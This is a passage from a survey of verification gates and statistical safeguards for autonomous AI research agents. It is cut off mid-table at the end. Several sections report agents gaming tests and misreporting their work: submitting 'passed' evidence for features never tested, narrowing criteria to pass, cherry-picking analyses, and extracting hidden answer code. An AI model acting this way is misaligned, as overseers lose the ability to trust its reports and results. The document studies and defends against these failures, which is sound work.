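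Even a good gate leaves the agent as variable as before. On 30 hidden test tasks, AgentGuardUtil solved 24 at least once in three tries and 16 in all three, while the baseline solved 20 and 15. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that their checks are stable but the agent writes a different draft each time.

### What makes a verdict binding

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and decides for itself when the result is good enough. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, move that decision outside the loop. They count something as an act of verification only if it meets four conditions:

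1. *Externality*: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the artifact.
2. *Authority*: the controller enforces the verdict, so the agent cannot treat it as advice.
3. *Pairing*: each verifier checks work against exactly one level of the specification, so a rejection shows where the fault arose.
4. *Bounded termination*: each level allows a limited number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

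ScientistTwo's simulated peer review fails the second and fourth conditions because a low score never stops a paper. Even a second call to the same model technically meets the first condition, although it will probably miss the same errors as the original call.

Afoud and Wu use "gate" only for a deterministic check, as distinct from a judge. A third component, the *guard*, controls the loop but does not check correctness. It might block a repeat of an identical tool call or shorten a long tool output. A limit on training hours in the filtering experiment would be a guard. When a system with both guards and checks improves, the guards may be the cause.

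The pilot study has exactly this problem. It used five questions that each require a chain of four facts, such as finding a person's birthplace, then the continent it lies on, then an explorer of that continent's coast, then the explorer's son. A small model with 8 billion parameters had to find the facts among 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors. Afoud and Wu ran it 47 times in five configurations:

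| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Guards and deterministic checks | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The same with a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| The same with a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two unverified configurations always reached the 12-step limit. Without the limit, they called the same tool repeatedly until the model provider cut them off. A guard against repeated calls might have prevented this on its own, and Afoud and Wu say they cannot attribute the improvement to verification until they test guards and checks separately.

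In nine cases, a verifier rejected an answer and then accepted a different one. Deterministic checks produced eight of these corrections without any extra model calls. A judge produced the ninth by rejecting a literal placeholder that the agent had submitted as its answer. Three lines of code were later enough to catch the same fault, which suggests building gates by running a judge during development and turning whatever it keeps catching into deterministic checks.

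Planning made the verified system worse. Only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that skipped planning. The plan split a budget of 12 steps among four subtasks, and a wrong answer to one subtask spoiled the later ones. The plan judge did not help. It rejected all five plans it reviewed because they did not guarantee what a search would return, although no plan can guarantee that.

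These numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Afoud and Wu report that the second pass with the best configuration reproduced the first exactly, so its eight correct answers seem to come from four questions. They report the same for the version with a planner, but two identical passes could not give its total of one correct answer. The task was also question answering, with no code, data or experiment to check. In a few informal runs, larger models did finish, but some of their answers were fluent and wrong, and only the judge rejected them. The balance between deterministic checks and judges may therefore differ for the models that run experiments.

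### Checking the criteria before the run

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) places one gate before each run and another after it. It applies these gates to small machine-learning tasks, such as training a model that matches images with text.

The first, the approval gate, checks the acceptance criteria. They must name the run, the files it will produce and the metrics it will record, with a type and range for each metric. The gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the criteria with a confidence of at least 0.7, so this gate is only partly deterministic.

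After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program that stores records of machine-learning runs, to check that the run exists, that it finished and that every required file is there. The gate also checks that the metrics fall within their ranges if the criteria require it. If MLflow does not respond, the work fails. If files are missing, the work goes back to regenerate the evidence, and if the run did not finish, it goes to runtime repair. Each repair phase allows at most two retries.

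When a metric falls outside its range, the work goes back to the acceptance criteria. This is risky because if the team in the filtering experiment had required a score above 70.0% and the model reached 69.6%, the agent could reconsider the requirement after seeing the score. The controller should let an agent correct a malformed criterion, but a person should approve any change to what counts as success.

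Chen tested three set-ups on eight tasks, with one run per task and one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, without verifiable evidence for any of them. Chen reports a 25% rate of false claims with only the verification gate and a rate of zero with both gates. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The gates and retries raised the total running time from 24 to 26 minutes.

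The drop from 25% to zero is misleading. Chen defines a false claim as a task the system marks as verified although its evidence fails. In the case studies of the two tasks behind the 25%, the verification gate rejected both, so no false claim got through. (The paper's tables also disagree on whether five or six of the eight tasks passed in this set-up.) The approval gate instead saved the computing time for two runs that were bound to fail. The 100% rate without gates also needs care, because logging to MLflow was optional in that set-up and unrecorded work fails the test even if it is sound.

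One of the two tasks also shows how an agent can pass by promising less. The agent proposed eight metrics, but its code computed only five. The approval gate rejected the proposal, the agent dropped the other three, and the task passed. If the team had needed one of those three, the gate would have helped remove it. The approval gate should therefore compare the criteria with the original question as well as with the code.

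### Stopping instead of claiming success

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) has the narrower aim of preventing an agent from reporting success it hasn't checked. A model turns the goal into a chain of states, each with an executable check. A scheduler then starts a fresh session for each unit of work. The session reads the saved state, does one thing, runs the check and saves the result. The system can reach "done" only through checks that ran and passed.

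Deng proves that such a system makes no false claim of success under three assumptions. Write g₁, …, gₙ for the conditions checked on the way to "done", and G for the goal:

- Whenever the check for gᵢ passes, gᵢ is true.
- The system reaches "done" only if the check for every gᵢ ran and passed.
- If all the conditions are true, so is the goal: (g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ G.

The proof takes one step per assumption. If the system outputs "done", every check passed, so every condition is true, and therefore the goal is too. This doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. A check that wrongly fails can stop work that would have succeeded, but it can't create a false success.

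The third assumption is the weak point, because a language model writes the conditions and may leave something out. Deng therefore audits each plan before the work begins. A short script looks for obvious omissions, such as a file named in the goal but not in any check, and then a judge looks for subtler gaps.

The main experiment used 70 coding tasks, three models and five random seeds, for 1,050 runs per system. Deng compared Autopilot with Reflexion, in which an agent critiques its own attempts, and StateFlow, which has a similar chain of states but can reach "done" without passing a check.

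| System | Correct claims | False claims | Correct work, no claim | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 32 | 928 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 199 | 674 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 6 | 488 |

(The paper's own table credits Autopilot with 85 correct claims, but its row would then add up to 1,055 runs. The success rates reported elsewhere in the paper imply 80.)

Deng reports headline false-claim rates of 0.95% for Autopilot, 8.10% for Reflexion and 25.05% for StateFlow. These are shares of all runs, including the 866 Autopilot runs that the audit stopped before the agent had done anything. Among claims of success, 11% of Autopilot's were false, compared with 48% of Reflexion's and 47% of StateFlow's. That difference is still large. The serious drawback is that Autopilot solved none of the real software issues in its 750 runs on SWE-bench Lite. On the remaining, smaller tasks,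 its rate of false claims was statistically indistinguishable from StateFlow's.

A gate can avoid false passes by blocking everything, so a low rate of false claims means little unless we also know how much sound work the gate stopped. In an earlier pilot, Deng found that the audit blocked seven of 35 runs in which the agent would have produced correct work.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test of enforcement. It treats labels such as "tested" and "reviewed" as claims by a coding agent, and the work changes status only if fresh evidence, tied to the current version of the source code, satisfies the gate. In 31 of 1,800 runs, a simple loop amplified work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. With the gates, this happened in two of 1,800 runs.

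Another comparison used a loop that had a reviewer but did not enforce its verdict. With roughly the same amount of computation, this loop had 14 such failures, while the gated loop had two. So most of the remaining improvement came with making the verdict binding, the condition Afoud and Wu call authority. However, the failures were rare even in the simple loop, and the test covered only 24 tasks and one family of models.

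The three systems also differ in what a pass establishes. In EviBound, a pass mostly means that a record and some files exist. In Proof-or-Stop, it means that the evidence is current and belongs to the version of the code being checked. In Goal-Autopilot, it means that a particular check ran and returned true. A pass in any of these systems does not guarantee that the gate required the right evidence.

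### Which evidence deserves more trust

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) separates hard evidence from soft. Hard evidence can be checked without trusting the agent's internal state, for example by rerunning a test or looking up a citation. The agent's account of its own reasoning is soft. In their survey, Ding and colleagues divide signals more finely, into eight tiers. They rank a signal by whether passing the check means the claim is true, and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without having earned it. The right-hand column applies their tiers to the filtering experiment, except where the experiment has no suitable case.

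| Tier | Signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checked by a program | A proof that the selection code never keeps a document rated below 4 |
| 2 | Executable test | Running the filter on 100 documents with known ratings |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | None here; AutoDNA read its stored data back from the DNA |
| 4 | Comparison with a cited source | Finding the 70.0% baseline in the record it came from |
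| 5 | Learned or proxy score | The hosted model's ratings, as a stand-in for useful training data |
| 6 | Expert judgment | A team member's review of the plan |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Three agents approving the plan |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | The agent's statement that its code is correct |

Even a proof assistant can confirm only that a formal statement follows from its premises, not that the statement means what the researchers intended. At the second tier, a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism, as it did for the agents that separated muons from electrons.

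The order of the middle tiers is debatable. Ding and colleagues rank learned scores above expert judgment, but they also warn that agents can game learned scores. A test is better than an expert for checking whether the filter drops the right documents, but it can't establish whether the benchmark is worth improving. The ranking is most useful for choosing between two signals about the same question.

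It also applies to individual claims, not to whole systems. In the filtering experiment, a test can establish that the selection code works, while the explanation of why the filter helps is supported only by a model's opinion. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-supported claim tends to make the others seem more credible. A gate record should therefore list the evidence for each claim separately. It should also give the source of that evidence, because a deterministic check on a log is no more reliable than the log.

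Much automated review of research still relies on reading the text. Times Higher Education reports on an alphaXiv preprint about 936 studies carried out by AI agents over 12 weeks. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. When evaluation relied on the manuscript alone, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the experimental code. In the final week, one of the labs started its own journal, where running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. The news report does not include the number of flaws, and a journal that existed for at most a week cannot have reviewed many papers.

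Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tested how well verifiers could pick the best of five recorded attempts at each command-line task. A verifier that only read the transcripts chose correctly on 24 of the 36 tasks that had both good and bad attempts. Their own system used the same model but also inspected files and ran programs in the environment each attempt had left behind, and it received credit for 30.

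In Sun and colleagues' system, one model writes the acceptance criteria without seeing the attempt, so an agent cannot narrow its goal to whatever it managed to do. Other models propose checks, run them and review the results, but an ordinary program computes the verdict and never counts a crashed or missing check as a pass. The gap of six tasks may be somewhat inflated because attempts could tie for first place, and a task counted as solved if any tied attempt was correct. This favors a verifier that gives a few broad verdicts over one that gives fine-grained scores. A different model reading only transcripts also reached about 28.

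Running the code also has limits. In the ScientistTwo audit, the scores came out right even for papers that misdescribed their method. *Beyond the Text* (2026) introduces ReAgent, which checks the claims in agent-written papers against their code, but notes in its limitations section that a paper and its code can agree perfectly even when the experiment is badly designed.

### Faults that the check does not express

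A deterministic check always passes a fault that its rule does not cover. In one VReAct run, the agent had to find the son of an Italian navigator. It picked the wrong navigator at the second step, and at the third it looked for the explorer of a region but used that navigator's name as the region. Every check passed because each intermediate answer existed, had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph, but the answers did not fit together. Afoud and Wu propose a check that compares the type one step produces with the type the next step needs. It would have caught the person used as a region, but the pilot did not include it.

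A model that writes checks can change or omit part of the goal. In one of Deng's early tests, the goal asked for a file called `hello.py`, but the planning model wrote checks for `hellopy.py`. Another goal listed several kinds of dangerous file path that the program must reject, and the model reduced the list to a single check for an error. The agent satisfied these checks and reported success. The remedy is to compare the checks with the goal item by item before work starts, just as backward and forward tracing compares requirements with code.

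A good check can become unreliable over time. *Bounded Loops* distinguishes a stale gate, which rejects sound work because its reference data are out of date, from a hollow one, which still runs but no longer constrains anything because the artifacts it checks have changed. A hollow gate is harder to notice because it doesn't block sound work and prompt complaints. For example, if the agent started storing its documents in compressed files, a text search for benchmark questions would find no matches even if the documents contained them.

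*Bounded Loops* proposes periodically running each gate on a fixed set of artifacts and tracking how many faulty ones it lets through. For the filtering experiment, the team could plant a few benchmark questions in a test copy of each new dataset, in whatever format the agent currently uses. If the search misses them, the controller should treat the check as broken and the real dataset as unverified.

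### Rules that exist only in the plan

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous research program that was learning to recognize songs from live recordings. Meiklejohn told it to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the program had paired the recordings and divided the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in one pair during training and in another during testing. The test therefore partly measured how well the program recognized performances it already knew. After Meiklejohn corrected the split, the reported score fell.

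He started again with a stricter written method. It reserved every performance of five songs, 25 recordings in all, for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from reading them. The written method also ruled out treating the first and last 90 seconds of every track as composed music, but the code did so anyway.

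Deleting the old work did not solve the problem either. Meiklejohn later found 1,120 files from the two abandoned attempts in storage outside the project folder. A subsequent attempt had loaded 131 of them while calculating a threshold, but removing them barely changed the threshold.

This is one person's account of his own project, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But a program could have enforced each of these rules as the project ran. It can reject a split in which any performance occurs on both sides, withhold the reserved recordings until the controller records their release, and stop a run whose settings contradict the method.

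The filtering experiment has the same weakness if the agent may score its model without limit. It could try several rating cut-offs and keep the one with the best benchmark score, even if the plan forbids this. The controller should hold the benchmark answers itself and return a score only for runs the plan allows.

### Evidence within the agent's reach

Even a check that runs is unreliable if the agent can write the evidence the check reads. *Nidus* (2026) reports that during the development of an engineering system, an agent submitted evidence with the status "passed" for features it had never tested. The system now enforces the order of its gates, so a delivery fails if evidence from an earlier gate is missing. This stops an agent from skipping a test, but the agent can still invent the result unless the program that runs the test writes the record.

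EviBound has the same weakness. Chen correctly argues that nobody can fake a run identifier without logging a run to MLflow, but the agent's code does the logging and decides what to log. An empty file with the right name would pass a check that only looks for the file. This is why the controller in the filtering experiment records the hashes and step counts itself, in storage the agent can't write to. In tests of this kind of protection, Proof-or-Stop used signed records and rejected all 18 kinds of tampering.

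An agent can also work toward passing the check instead of reaching the goal, without tampering with the evidence. If it knows which 100 documents the test uses, it can write code that handles those and little else. Repeated rejections make this easier, because each one reveals something about the check. The team can keep some test cases hidden, change them between attempts and return a description of the fault instead of the exact case. These measures also slow honest repairs, so they're most worthwhile for steps where a false pass would do serious harm.

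*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which a research agent gamed its scoring. In two of them, the agents' own reports disclosed the exploit before the operator found it in the scores. Reading such reports takes little effort and is worth doing, because a gate can reject work when the agent admits to an exploit. The reports in the other two incidents gave no such warning, so a gate cannot accept work just because the agent's report admits nothing.

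## Accepting or rejecting a result that varies from run to run

The claim that the filter helps can be false even if every artifact in the filtering experiment passes its checks, because a correctly recorded score of 71.0% may be due to seed noise. The claim is about what usually happens, so its gate needs evidence from more than one run.

### The mean over seeds

The pipeline produces the score f(s) when run with seed s, and μ is the average of f(s) over all the seeds the team could have used. The gate should test the difference between μ for the filtered data and μ for the unfiltered data. Nobody can observe μ directly, but the average score of n runs estimates it with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ, the seed noise, is the standard deviation of the score across seeds.

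Suppose σ is 0.8 points, and the team has trained on the unfiltered data so often that it knows the baseline mean is 70.0%. The agent tries ten versions of the filter, trains the model once with each and picks the highest score. If none of the versions has any effect, the scores are ten random draws around 70.0%. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.54 × 0.8 ≈ 1.2 points. The agent would therefore report, on average, about 71.2% for a filter that doesn't work. The chance that at least one of the ten beats 70.0% is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

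A better gate trains the model with the chosen version on five fresh seeds, ignoring the ten original scores, and passes the claim if the new mean is at least 70.6%. The standard error is now 0.8/√5 ≈ 0.36 points, so a useless filter passes only 4.7% of the time. If the team applied the same threshold to the best of the ten original scores, a useless filter would pass 92% of the time.

More seeds mainly reduce the number of good filters that the gate blocks:

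| Fresh seeds | Pass mark | False passes, no true gain | False blocks, true gain of 1.0 | False blocks, true gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 5.2% | 65% | 84% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 4.7% | 13% | 61% |
| 20 | 70.3% | 4.7% | under 0.1% | 13% |

Detecting a gain half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many runs, so the team should specify in the plan the smallest gain that would justify the runs needed to detect it.

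These rates assume that the 70.0% baseline is exact. If it is the mean of five runs, the false-pass rate of the five-seed gate rises from 4.7% to about 12%, and if it comes from a single run, to about 25%. The team would then have to raise the pass mark or train more baselines. If the team doesn't know σ beforehand and estimates it from the same five runs, it also has to raise the mark to about 70.8%.

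The agent may submit only one version to the gate. If it could submit all ten, each with five fresh seeds, the chance that at least one useless version passes would be 38%. The new mean must also exclude the scores that led the agent to pick that version. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect of breaking this rule in simulated model comparisons in which no candidate deserved to pass. A candidate chosen on separate data passed in 0.052% of trials. When the simulation picked the most favorable of 64 variants and tested it on the same data, the rate was 3.802%. Testing it on fresh data instead lowered the rate to 0.063%, so searching through many variants does no harm if the final decision uses new evidence.

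### AutoResearch's audit

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent's research loop at MIT that uses a gate of this kind. Its AutoResearch system is different from Karpathy's autoresearch. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tunes the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft. The networks learn by imitating an optimal-control solver, a program that computes the least-effort thrust for a given starting position.

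The agent can change only the settings in one marked block of the training script, such as the learning rate or the width of the network. The physics, the solver, the data and the scoring are outside the block, and a program rejects any setting that isn't already in the block. The agent also doesn't see the baseline or the target score, so it can't aim for them.

Before each run, the agent has to submit a hypothesis, the change it wants to make, the mechanism it expects and a failure prediction, which is a numerical result that would count against the idea. A program then labels the run as confirmed, regressed or within noise by comparing its score with the previous best, not with the prediction. The program logs every proposal, including those whose runs crash.

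When the search stops, an audit trains the default configuration on ten seeds to measure its mean and the seed noise σ. The audit then retrains the agent's leading configurations on fresh seeds and accepts a configuration only if its new mean beats the default's by at least 2σ. If the problem has a safety constraint, every fresh run must also satisfy it. Finally, *leave-one-out pruning* returns each changed setting to its default, one at a time, to find out which changes matter.

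Jain and Linares ran the agent once on each of two problems. In the rendezvous problem, the spacecraft has to reach a target, and the metric is its average final distance from the target in meters. In the docking problem, the spacecraft starts on the far side of a spherical keep-out zone and has to fly around it. The docking score is the average final distance plus ten times the fraction of time spent inside the zone. Lower is better on both metrics.

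| | Rendezvous | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Default configuration, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Agent's experiments | 57 | 23 |
| Agent's best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Accepted configuration, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Improvement over the default | 15.0σ | 5.2σ |
| Best run of random search | 0.635 (60 trials) | 6.46 (24 trials) |

On both problems, the audit accepted a different configuration from the one with the best single run. The docking network that scored 0.33 in a single run averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds and varied a lot, while a wider network averaged 0.38. A gate that selected by best single run would have picked the less reliable controller.

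Pruning showed that five changes mattered individually in the rendezvous problem and four did not. But undoing those four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so the audit kept all nine. For docking, only the number of demonstrations and the amount of training mattered individually, and a configuration with just those two changes still passed. The learning rate had also seemed important until Jain and Linares used more seeds to measure the seed noise.

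The comparison with random search is weaker evidence than the audit. For rendezvous, the agent could train for longer than any of the random trials did, and Jain and Linares call that comparison suggestive. For docking, none of the 24 random configurations met the safety and success requirements, whereas the agent's accepted configuration met them on all ten seeds. More than half of the random trials ran with a filter that corrects unsafe thrust commands turned off, and all of those entered the keep-out zone. The agent always left the filter on, but the random trials with it on never learned to dock, so the filter explains only part of the gap. With one campaign per problem, it is also unknown how often the agent would find such a good configuration again.

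The 2σ rule would be a poor fit for the filtering experiment. It sets the threshold at two standard deviations of a single run, so the filter would have to gain 1.6 points no matter how many seeds the team used. With five fresh seeds, the rule would reject a filter with a true gain of 1.0 point 95% of the time. The rule works for the spacecraft because the default configurations were poor and the improvements were very large.

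### Repeating a run without a statistical threshold

*Curie* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one validator compares the experimental setup with the plan and looks for placeholders and hard-coded values. Another runs the code several times in a clean environment to find errors and inconsistent output. A separate module prevents agents from running an experiment that has not passed validation, and each agent can write only to its own part of the record.

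On 46 computer-science tasks, with five trials each, Curie running on GPT-4o got 97.9% of the designs right on average and produced working, consistent code for 78.1%. Its conclusions were correct in 36.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the best baseline, the coding agent OpenHands. The procedures clearly helped, but code that ran consistently often did not lead to a correct conclusion. GPT-4o is old by now and a language-model judge graded most of the results, so the gap between the stages is more informative than the exact scores.

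Curie's repeated runs can reveal that a result is unstable, but unlike AutoResearch's audit, they don't include a rule for how large an improvement must be relative to the noise. An experiment needs both kinds of check, because running a wrongly implemented filter with five seeds will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Sequential tests for expensive runs

If each training run costs thousands of dollars, the team will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But computing a p-value after each new seed and stopping when it falls below 0.05 raises the false-pass rate, from 5% to about 13% with five checks. (A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.) *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that if the team never stops checking, the p-value will eventually fall below the threshold by chance. It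 also warns against multiplying or averaging p-values from separate studies, since neither the product nor the average is a valid p-value.

An *e-value* avoids both problems. It is a nonnegative number computed from the data, and its average is at most 1 if there is no effect. It can be thought of as the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the "no effect" hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a large payoff is evidence against the hypothesis.

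When there is no effect, the chance of a false pass at an e-value threshold of 20 is at most 1/20. If the e-value reaches 20 with probability p, its average is at least 20p, and that average cannot exceed 1. In general, a threshold of 1/α limits the chance of a false pass to at most α.

The team can multiply the e-values from successive runs, much as a gambler stakes earlier winnings on the next bet. If there is no effect, and each e-value averages at most 1 whatever happened in earlier runs, then the running product also averages at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the product after every run and stop whenever it likes.

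For the filtering experiment, the team could bet on a true gain of 1.0 point. The e-value of a run with score x is then the probability density of x if the mean is 71.0%, divided by its density if the mean is 70.0%. With σ = 0.8, this works out as

e = exp(1.56 × (x − 70) − 0.78).

Here is how four invented runs would add up:

| Run | Score | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 2.99 | 2.99 |
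| 2 | 70.7% | 1.37 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 71.4% | 4.08 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 71.1% | 2.55 | 42.5 |

The product passes 20 after the fourth run, so the gate accepts the claim and the team can stop without using the rest of its budget. If the filter did nothing, a typical run would score 70.0% and multiply the product by 0.46, and the team could soon give up. The bound depends on using the correct σ and baseline.

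A trained model's answers to 1,000 questions all depend on the same seed, so they should count as one run rather than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence that the filter works. In one of Guo's simulations, where the observations within each cluster were strongly correlated, treating every observation as new evidence let a worthless candidate through 72.8% of the time. Treating each cluster as a single piece of evidence reduced this to 1.27%.

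An e-value also limits the chance of a false adoption in only one comparison. When Guo applied a valid test to one worthless candidate after another, 99.9% of the simulated searches had adopted at least one by the 500th candidate. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. If 5% were split equally over ten candidates, the first adoption would require an e-value of 200, and the threshold would then fall to 100. This rule limits the expected share of adoptions that are false. Guo's gate used such a rule and required evidence of improvement in two separate test environments. It made no false adoptions in 5,000 simulated searches, but it adopted only 20% to 25% of the real improvements. A gate that only compared means in both environments adopted 87% of them, and 3.4% of its adoptions were false. For a step that uses few resources and that the agent can easily undo,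 comparing means might be the better choice. None of these simulations involved language-model agents.

### POPPER and its error rates

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, an agent system that uses e-values. One agent derives a measurable consequence of a hypothesis, and a second writes and runs a statistical test of it. POPPER converts the test's p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and multiplies it into a running product. At an error rate of 10%, the system accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10.

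One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signaling protein. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1.0, which cut the total to 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues (p = 0.0088) raised it to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value, and the fourth, on rare genetic variants (p = 0.00047), brought the total to 30.78. These figures fit κ = 0.5 only if the failed third test counted as a p-value of 1.0 and halved the total. This is cautious, since ignoring the failure would have given about 61.

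The guarantee depends on assumptions that the agents could break. Each test has to follow from the hypothesis, because disproving an irrelevant statement gives no evidence about the hypothesis. POPPER therefore uses another model to reject irrelevant tests. The agent must also choose each test without seeing the data for it, so POPPER shows the agent only the names and descriptions of columns.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets, which destroys any real relationship. At a nominal false-positive rate of 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses on three benchmarks. The paper describes all three rates as below the nominal level, although the first is slightly above it and within the margin of error. POPPER accepted 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance checker, the false-positive rate rose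 to between 13% and 34%. Combining the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard technique that assumes independent tests, gave a false-positive rate of 17% to 31%.

The error control also depends on the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the false-positive rate was 23% on one benchmark and 78% on another. The mathematics was the same with both models, so the weaker model must have supplied invalid tests or p-values. Even in the main system, misread p-values were the most common cause of failure, at 36% of the errors examined. A controller can reduce that risk by taking the p-value directly from the statistical program's output.

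*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) supports trying to refute hypotheses but criticizes POPPER because its experiments only analyze existing databases. An agent might, for example, find a real association in an irrelevant cell type and take it as evidence of regulation. Shuffled data cannot show how often this happens, because shuffling removes the misleading associations along with the genuine ones. The measured 10% is therefore a rate for chance findings and gives little information about confounded ones.

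### How an agent wears out a test set

Fresh seeds protect the filtering experiment against lucky training runs, but the benchmark questions stay the same. A model that would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly can easily score 1.4 points higher or lower on a random sample of 1,000. If the agent sees its score after every attempt and keeps whatever raises it, it will select filters that happen to suit these particular questions. Such a filter scores well with any seed, so the five-seed gate would pass it. This can happen without anyone cheating, even if the agent never sees the questions.

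The simplest protection is to limit what the agent learns from each attempt. Suppose the controller returns only "pass" or "fail", and the agent stops at its first pass. Every result before that is "fail", so the questions can't affect which filter the agent tries next. Ten attempts then carry no more risk of a false pass than ten filters chosen in advance, and a false-pass rate of 0.5% for each keeps the total risk below 5%. If the controller returns exact scores, the next filter can depend on which of 1,001 possible values came back, and dividing the 5% among ten attempts is no longer enough.

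Guo cites another remedy, the reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. When the agent asks how well something performs, a program privately compares the results on the training data and the held-out data. If they roughly agree, the agent learns only the training result. If they don't, it receives the held-out result with random noise added, and the answer counts against a limited budget. This allows many more questions, but the noise can hide a one-point gain.

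The safest way to test the final claim is with a sealed set of questions that no earlier score has used. The controller opens the set once, for the version the agent has already committed to. If the claim fails and the agent revises the filter, the same questions no longer count as independent evidence. In Meiklejohn's music project, the agent had opened most of its reserved recordings early, but a concert on August 13 provided audio that nobody could have tuned the system to, because it had not existed during development. Meiklejohn reports that the system named the right song at least once in 10 of 12 performances. He doesn't treat this as an accuracy score, because the record of the show is incomplete.

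### Selective reporting by agents

An agent can also choose among ways of analyzing a single dataset. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. If the analysis had been fixed in advance, about 5% of the reports should have been statistically significant. The actual rates ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

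The request certainly encouraged selection, but more careful behavior doesn't necessarily prevent it. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because the results had also influenced which analyses they tried. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis of a well-known minimum-wage dataset, so selection varies with the model and the task.

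Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that runs the agent again on random subsamples of the data. (They call this replay, though it is re-execution in the sense used here.) The original analysis code sorts the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one and those where it is larger. Let a₁ be the share of the first group in which the agent chooses the same analysis again, and a₀ the share in the second group. The corrected p-value is

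p′ = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, p′ = p. If it reports p = 0.03 and chooses the analysis again in 60% of the favorable subsamples but only 25% of the others, p′ is 0.069 and the finding is no longer significant at the 5% level. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. The correction needs many runs of the agent, and it works poorly for a vague request because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. It also doesn't correct for a person rewording the request until the result looks good. Using fresh data is simpler, but many datasets record events that can't be repeated.

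Reading the final report won't reliably reveal this kind of selection. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap. On the immigration question, opposing agents still disagreed after the data had been shuffled to remove any real relationship.

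An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%), and a majority of a three-person panel of human experts agreed on 31 of 40 (78%). The experts often disagreed with each other, so the second figure is rough. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen model, which was usually defensible by itself. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the latest AI models seem to resist this kind of steering by personas. But a reviewer who sees one analysis still can't tell whether it was the only one run or the most convenient of 100. The gate for the claim therefore needs the controller's full log of attempts, and an analysis chosen from that log needs new evidence before it passes.

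### Which runs count

An agent or a team can also change a result by leaving out runs. If the filter does nothing and the team drops the worst of its five fresh runs because something seems to have gone wrong, the chance of a false pass rises from 4.7% to about 16%. There is often a plausible reason to drop a run, and people look for one mainly when the score is disappointing.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into a more extreme case in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

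| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
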